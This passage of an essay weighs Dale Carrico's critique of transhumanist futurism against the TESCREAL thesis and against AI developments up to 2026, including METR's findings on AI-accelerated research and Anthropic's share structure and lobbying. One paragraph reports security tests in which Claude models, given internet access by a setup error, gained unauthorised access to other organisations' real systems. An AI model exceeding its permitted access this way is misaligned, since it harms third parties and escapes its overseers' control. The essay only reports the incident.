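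In *More Everything Forever*, the science writer Adam Becker (2025) attacks Silicon Valley's obsession with what his publisher calls "immortality, AI paradise and limitless growth". These match Carrico's superlongevity, superintelligence and superabundance almost exactly. In an interview, *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, Becker also describes an ideology of technological salvation that unites uploading, the Singularity and the settlement of space. The match is poor evidence that he drew on Carrico, because he could have found the same three headings in transhumanists' own writing. Anissimov accepted Carrico's list, and Thomas reports that transhumanists speak of "three supers": longevity, intelligence and wellbeing.

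### The TESCREAL thesis

The best-known critique that resembles Carrico's comes from the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. They wanted to explain why so many companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with more intelligence than any so far. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres wrote in 2023 that the story "can get messy real fast", since it involves so many long words. TESCREAL was their shorthand. They coined it while Torres was curating a series on modern eugenics for the same site, as its publisher recalled in *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

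Their paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle", appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. A digest by Globaia describes the seven parts roughly as follows.

| Ideology | Central belief | Leading figures |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to transcend their biology | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can grow without limit, given free markets | Max More |
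| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring a rupture in history | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism | Posthuman descendants will spread through the universe and remake it | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI matters enormously | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
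| Longtermism | Shaping the far future matters more than nearly anything happening now | Nick Bostrom, Hilary Greaves |

Gebru and Torres argue that the bundle descends from Anglo-American eugenics. They call modern transhumanism a "second wave", in which individuals choose the improvements that states once imposed. According to Globaia, they note that Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. They cite 1996 messages in which leading figures on the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence, and Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, which listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people are having more children. They also quote Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, on a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested, which took points away from candidates with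 an average IQ.

Huxley's presidency is the weakest of this evidence. Thomas counts the economist John Maynard Keynes and William Beveridge, the architect of the British welfare state, among the followers of Francis Galton, who coined the term "eugenics", yet few people would conclude from this that the welfare state is eugenic. The mailing list and the scoring system are more damaging because they show people inside these movements ranking human beings by intelligence within living memory, but they do not show that anyone wants to build AGI for that reason.

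Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on ancestry. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they write that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system like "AGI" for safety. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks instead. The argument is strong because no tester can list in advance everything that people will do with a general-purpose system. Testers can still look for particular dangers, such as skill at breaking into computers, and finding one is informative even if failing to find one proves little. Their position is also close to that of some groups they criticise. The Future of Life Institute, which they count among longtermist organisations, called in 2023 for a pause on giant AI experiments.

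### How close the two critiques are

Both critiques find a religion in futurism. Carrico matched each promise to an attribute of God, while Gebru and Torres stress a pairing of utopia and apocalypse, which they compare to Christianity. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, adopts their account and argues that the fear of apocalypse drives believers to build superintelligence first. This argument addresses why the same people dread the technology and work on it, which Carrico's table does not. A simpler explanation is that somebody who expects a careless rival to build a dangerous machine has a reason to build it first, with or without a religious temperament.

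The two critiques use the word "eugenics" differently. In an article that the P2P Foundation reprinted, Carrico wrote that valuing one narrow idea of perfection over the variety of lives people want "amounts all too often to straightforward eugenicism". His complaint was about who decides what counts as an improvement, so he could also make it against bioconservatives, and it did not depend on tracing the origins of transhumanist ideas. Transhumanists can reply that they leave the decision to each individual, and to that extent the charge does not apply to them. But Thomas notes that they also tend to assume a superior rationality towards which everyone is progressing, which brings back the single standard Carrico objected to.

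The two critiques make nearly the same argument about money and power. Carrico held that talk of existential risk helps established interests bypass democratic debate. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, charges that AGI developers centralise power while using the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. Gebru and Torres had more evidence, because by then the donors were numerous and well known. They could name the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz as well as Thiel.

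Later critics also had better evidence that futurists neglect living people. Carrico had to infer this from what transhumanists chose to talk about, whereas longtermists openly defend a version of it. Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10<sup>58</sup> digital people, so many that a tiny change in their chances of existing would outweigh any present good. Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2019 that, as a first step in judging an action, one may often ignore its effects over the next hundred or even thousand years. Whether that is right depends on how much the lives of possible people count, which is a question in population ethics. Carrico's goofog parody was aimed at made-up numbers and does not settle that question.

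Carrico and Torres disagree most sharply about extinction. Torres, who wrote *Human Extinction*, a history of the science and ethics of the subject, regards extinction as a serious danger, and so can reject the longtermists' utopia while sharing some of their fears. Carrico had dismissed AI catastrophe as a "made up non-risk". Anyone who now thinks AI is dangerous can accept much of the TESCREAL critique but would have to reject part of Carrico's.

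These similarities don't show that Gebru or Torres learned anything from Carrico. Torres told the writer R.U. Sirius, in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, that they first encountered transhumanism in the mid-2000s and criticized it in their second published paper. Carrico was most active in those years, so Torres may have come across him, but the dates don't prove it. The nearest thing to a documented connection is Thomas's book, in which Thomas cites Carrico and thanks Torres for reading the thesis, related articles or drafts. That doesn't show that Torres read the page on Carrico or took anything from it.

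### Replies to TESCREAL

Hughes was among the first to object. In a 2023 article for the IEET, Carrico's former institute, he and Eli Sennesh called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. They wanted the left to have its own futurism. Thomas's history gives them some support. The biologist J.B.S. Haldane and the physicist J.D. Bernal, whose writings of the 1920s anticipated much of transhumanism, were known as "red scientists", and Haldane rejected Galton's eugenics. An account that traces transhumanism only through Huxley omits both men. Thomas adds that they naively assumed scientific progress would bring moral progress, the assumption Carrico had criticized in their successors.

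In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan asked whether the label "actually tell[s] us anything". Brennan describes the term as referring to a loosely connected group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley. The best argument for the label is that the same people appear in several of the movements it covers. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, was an active Extropian and helped to found longtermism, while Yudkowsky links the Extropians to the singularitarians and the rationalists. Cosmism fits least well, since it rests almost entirely on Goertzel. But people who share a history can still want opposite things. Some of those covered by the label are racing to build AGI and others are campaigning to stop them, so it can't be used to predict what any of them will do next.

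Torres has since made the claim bolder. The term began as a way to avoid long words, but the reference entry *TESCREAL* uses it for a "movement" that dates back to the early 1990s and gave rise to the race for AGI. This claim is easier to attack than the original shorthand, because a movement needs some common purpose. The thesis has still continued to spread among academic critics of AI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites the 2024 paper, and *Whose Safety?* builds on it to argue that the humanity AI safety promises to save does not really include Black people.

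Some of these objections apply to Carrico too. "Robot Cult" lumps people together at least as crudely as TESCREAL does, and Hughes had complained years earlier that singularitarians were only one subculture among transhumanists. This objection is weaker where Carrico criticizes a way of talking, because people who disagree about everything else can share it. The objection that an idea's ancestry does not make it false hardly applies to him, since he seldom argued from ancestry, but the same objection can be made to his arguments about people's motives.

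Like the TESCREAL critics, he was confident that describing these ideologies accurately would largely discredit them. Truthdig's *Go West, Weird Man* remarked that most people "naturally recoil" from them once they see them clearly, and described a believer who wore a bicycle helmet even in the car, to protect the brain on which resurrection would depend. The story doesn't address whether the brain could in fact be revived, which is what the anonymous commenter of 2007 would have asked.

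## Carrico's claims set against events up to 2026

Nobody could have settled the commenter's question in 2007, but there is now a good deal of evidence about AI. Carrico dated his blog posts, so readers can compare what he wrote with what happened.

### AI risk and its scientific standing

In September 2007, in the comments under *More on Superlativity (The Exchange Continues)*, Carrico told singularitarians to attend to "actually-existing malware" instead of "made up non-risks". In 2009 he wrote on his blog that no "actually-serious scientists or policy makers" shared the movement's preoccupations, which he listed as thousand-year lifespans, uploaded minds, superintelligent "Robot Gods" and cheap desktop machines that could make anything. In January 2016, just after the death of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, he wrote that AI "has never yet arrived".

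Carrico's remark about scientists was close to the truth when he made it. In 2008 and 2009 the main professional society for AI research convened a panel of leading researchers to discuss the field's long-term future. The panel considered the "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, and most members were sceptical. Serious scientists had considered the idea, but few were preoccupied with it.

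The remark is wrong today. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, chairs an international assessment of AI risks, published as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The report concluded that some risks of general-purpose AI were already causing documented harm, while others were more uncertain but could be severe.

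Several governments also run institutes that study or test advanced models, but their priorities differ. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), South Korea's institute counts loss of control over AI as part of its job, while its American counterpart concentrates on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper found only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, which gives Carrico some support. But weak evidence for a risk does not make it a "non-risk", and the paper recommends that governments keep monitoring it.

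METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has since studied the mechanism that mattered most to singularitarians, AI speeding up AI development. It examined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for about eleven weeks using internal data and interviews with staff. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation, and its best guess was that most of the speed-up came from AI.

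The estimate is rough. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. So METR did not find an intelligence explosion, but it did find, in a company's own records, an early form of the process that Carrico had treated as fantasy.

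Carrico's doubts about machine intelligence have fared worse. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that he found it with Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

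Carrico argued in 2013 that the champions of AI ignored the bodily and social sides of intelligence. Claude has no body, yet it helped to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Alpöge took part, so the proof does not show what a machine can do alone. Proofs are also something a computer can check, like much of the work METR measured. But the claim that AI has never arrived is now defensible only if "AI" means something like a complete artificial person.

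Carrico's contrast between real malware and imaginary AI dangers no longer holds either. Computer security was the practical problem Carrico wanted singularitarians to work on, and AI models have since become part of that problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which a setup error gave Claude models internet access and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

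This evidence refutes the claims that the risks were made up and that nobody serious shared the concern. It does not show that superintelligence or human extinction will happen. Rapid progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to less clearly defined work, and a model that intrudes on a few systems during a faulty test is far less capable than one that could overpower humanity. The evidence also does not show that singularitarians had good reasons for their views in 2007, since people are sometimes right for reasons other than the ones they gave.

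Carrico also thought early arguments about possible futures would not help the people who eventually had to deal with powerful AI. This now looks doubtful. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose founder, Paul Christiano, had spent years writing about AI risk, partly on LessWrong.

### Uploading, nanofactories and thousand-year lives

Carrico's scepticism about the rest of his 2009 list has held up. Nobody has uploaded a person or knows how to. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring map does not by itself show how each connection behaves.

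Nobody has built a desktop nanofactory, a general-purpose machine that builds goods from the molecule up. Chemists can make molecular machines, and three of them shared a Nobel Prize for this in 2016. Biochemists can also design new proteins for particular purposes. Carrico said he took nanoscale achievements of this kind seriously.

Jeanne Calment, who died in France in 1997 at 122, still holds the record for the longest human life. S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024) that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the places where people live longest.

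A transhumanist could answer that these things were always supposed to come after superintelligent AI, which would do the research. The answer is consistent, and recent progress in AI makes it less far-fetched than it was. But it also means no failure in medicine or nanotechnology can count against the promise until superintelligence exists.

### Service to the powerful

Carrico wrote on the P2P Foundation's blog that superlative talk helps incumbents who "portray themselves as more knowledgeable" about accelerating technology and use this to get around democratic deliberation. Anthropic is a good test case because former OpenAI employees founded it as an AI safety company, and it has since become one of the most powerful firms in the industry.

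Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that a trust elects most of the board, and that its trustees may not directly own the company's stock. On almost all other matters, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1% of the vote, so public shareholders get almost no control.

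This partly resembles the rule by a knowing few that Carrico warned of in 2008. But Mark Zuckerberg has similar control over Meta without any theory of existential risk, and an ordinary share structure would have given more power to Anthropic's investors, not to voters.

A leaked bill is better evidence for Carrico, because a company that warns the public about its own technology was privately helping to write the rules for it. In October 2026 Politico published draft legislation that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates judged the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said the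 wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. This may well be true, but a company that wanted to protect trade secrets would say the same. Citizens who want to know how fast AI is improving itself therefore have to rely on a summary of evidence they can't see. Carrico's worry about expert knowledge replacing public deliberation applies quite directly here.

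The evidence against Carrico comes from people whose fear of AI leads them to oppose the companies building it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit known for a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, organised another statement in November 2026. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), so they did not all fear extinction. But the organisers certainly took that risk seriously, and it led them to criticise a powerful company.

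In that month's midterm elections, wealthy industry donors opposed campaigners for stricter rules. One industry group, Leading the Future, had started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Transformer (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that the industry's groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, although AI seemed to decide few races. If talk of AI danger simply served incumbents, they would have had little reason to spend so much opposing people who warn of it. The campaigners' side had a wealthy donor too, however, since Anthropic had given $20 million to a group that supports regulation.

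Carrico's charge therefore applies better to how some companies have used the fear than to the fear itself. He was right in 2007 that building such systems would take the resources of large corporations. He also guessed that the authorities would shut down any small group that came close and jail its staff. OpenAI started as a small nonprofit in 2015, and Microsoft later invested billions of dollars in it.

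### Distraction from present harms

Carrico also charged that imaginary dangers distracted from real ones, and Gebru and Torres make a similar complaint. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how worried the groups were about different risks.

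The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms. People in every group worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This counts against the idea that attention to one danger automatically reduces concern about another, at least among ordinary readers.

But the experiments leave much of Carrico's charge untested. Participants read a few headlines and answered questions soon afterwards, whereas he was writing about years of press coverage. Hoes and Gilardi also measured concern, which people can extend to several problems at once. Legislative time and research budgets are limited, so spending more on one risk may mean spending less on another. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* makes this point about the institutes that oversee AI, which have to divide limited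 resources among many risks. A fair test of the charge would track budgets, staff and laws over several years.

### Altman's "The Gentle Singularity"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published the essay "The Gentle Singularity" on his blog in June 2025. It is a good test of Carrico's three-part definition of superlativity: a fixation on the far future, a transcendent meaning for technology, and identification in place of deliberation.

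The essay opens, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing can return. The image fits Carrico's definition because it gives a product cycle cosmic importance and suggests that the time for deciding whether to go ahead is over.

Altman then says that the change is so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". Carrico had noticed the same calm in Jack, the enthusiast of "The Gentle Seduction", although it sounds like the opposite of religious excitement. The similarity between that title and Altman's, "The Gentle Singularity", may be a coincidence.

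Altman then wrote that 2025 had brought agents able to do real cognitive work, that 2026 would probably bring systems that can "figure out novel insights", and that 2027 might bring robots that do tasks in the physical world. This timetable does not fit the definition well, because the dates are close and anyone can check the forecasts. The 2026 forecast was correct, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. A reader who treated it only as a symptom of Altman's hopes would have missed useful information.

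Altman expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With these "(and good governance)", he wrote, "we can theoretically have anything else." This is almost exactly what Carrico described as superabundance, and Altman mentions politics only in a parenthesis. He acknowledged that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear, but said the world would be getting rich enough to consider new policies. This also fits Carrico's definition, because Altman relies on future wealth to solve a problem that workers and governments already face.

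Altman also wanted researchers to solve the technical problem of making AI do what people want, and then to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He hoped the world would soon start discussing the "broad bounds" within which people could use it. Carrico would have welcomed the concern about fair distribution. But Altman invited the public to discuss the limits on superintelligence, not whether companies should build it.

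Near the end of "The Gentle Singularity", Sam Altman wrote that "Intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp", echoing an old promise about nuclear power. His closing line is phrased as a prayer: "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". The essay is clearly superlative in its language and its treatment of politics, but much less so in its forecasts, and it contains little about living longer.

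Carrico had argued that the fringe and the mainstream were continuous, and an essay like this from the head of a leading company supports that claim. There is also evidence of influence, since Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

The same evidence contradicts Carrico's claim, repeated in 2013, that the believers were marginal. By January 2016 he had noticed that Yudkowsky was "taken seriously by people who are taken seriously", and he named Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI a month earlier. But he still treated Yudkowsky as a ridiculous figure whose rich admirers ought to be embarrassed. In 2009 he had also written that superlative aims had no "specifiable impact on conduct in the real world", apart from showing that a person belonged to the group. But by Altman's account, those aims helped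 bring about a company whose products hundreds of millions of people use.

Altman has a commercial interest in persuading people that superintelligence is near, so he may have written the essay partly as marketing. That would make it what Carrico called mainstream futurology, but Altman's remark about Yudkowsky would place it with the believers. Carrico used the extreme version of futurology to expose the respectable one, which is harder when the head of a leading company publishes the extreme version.
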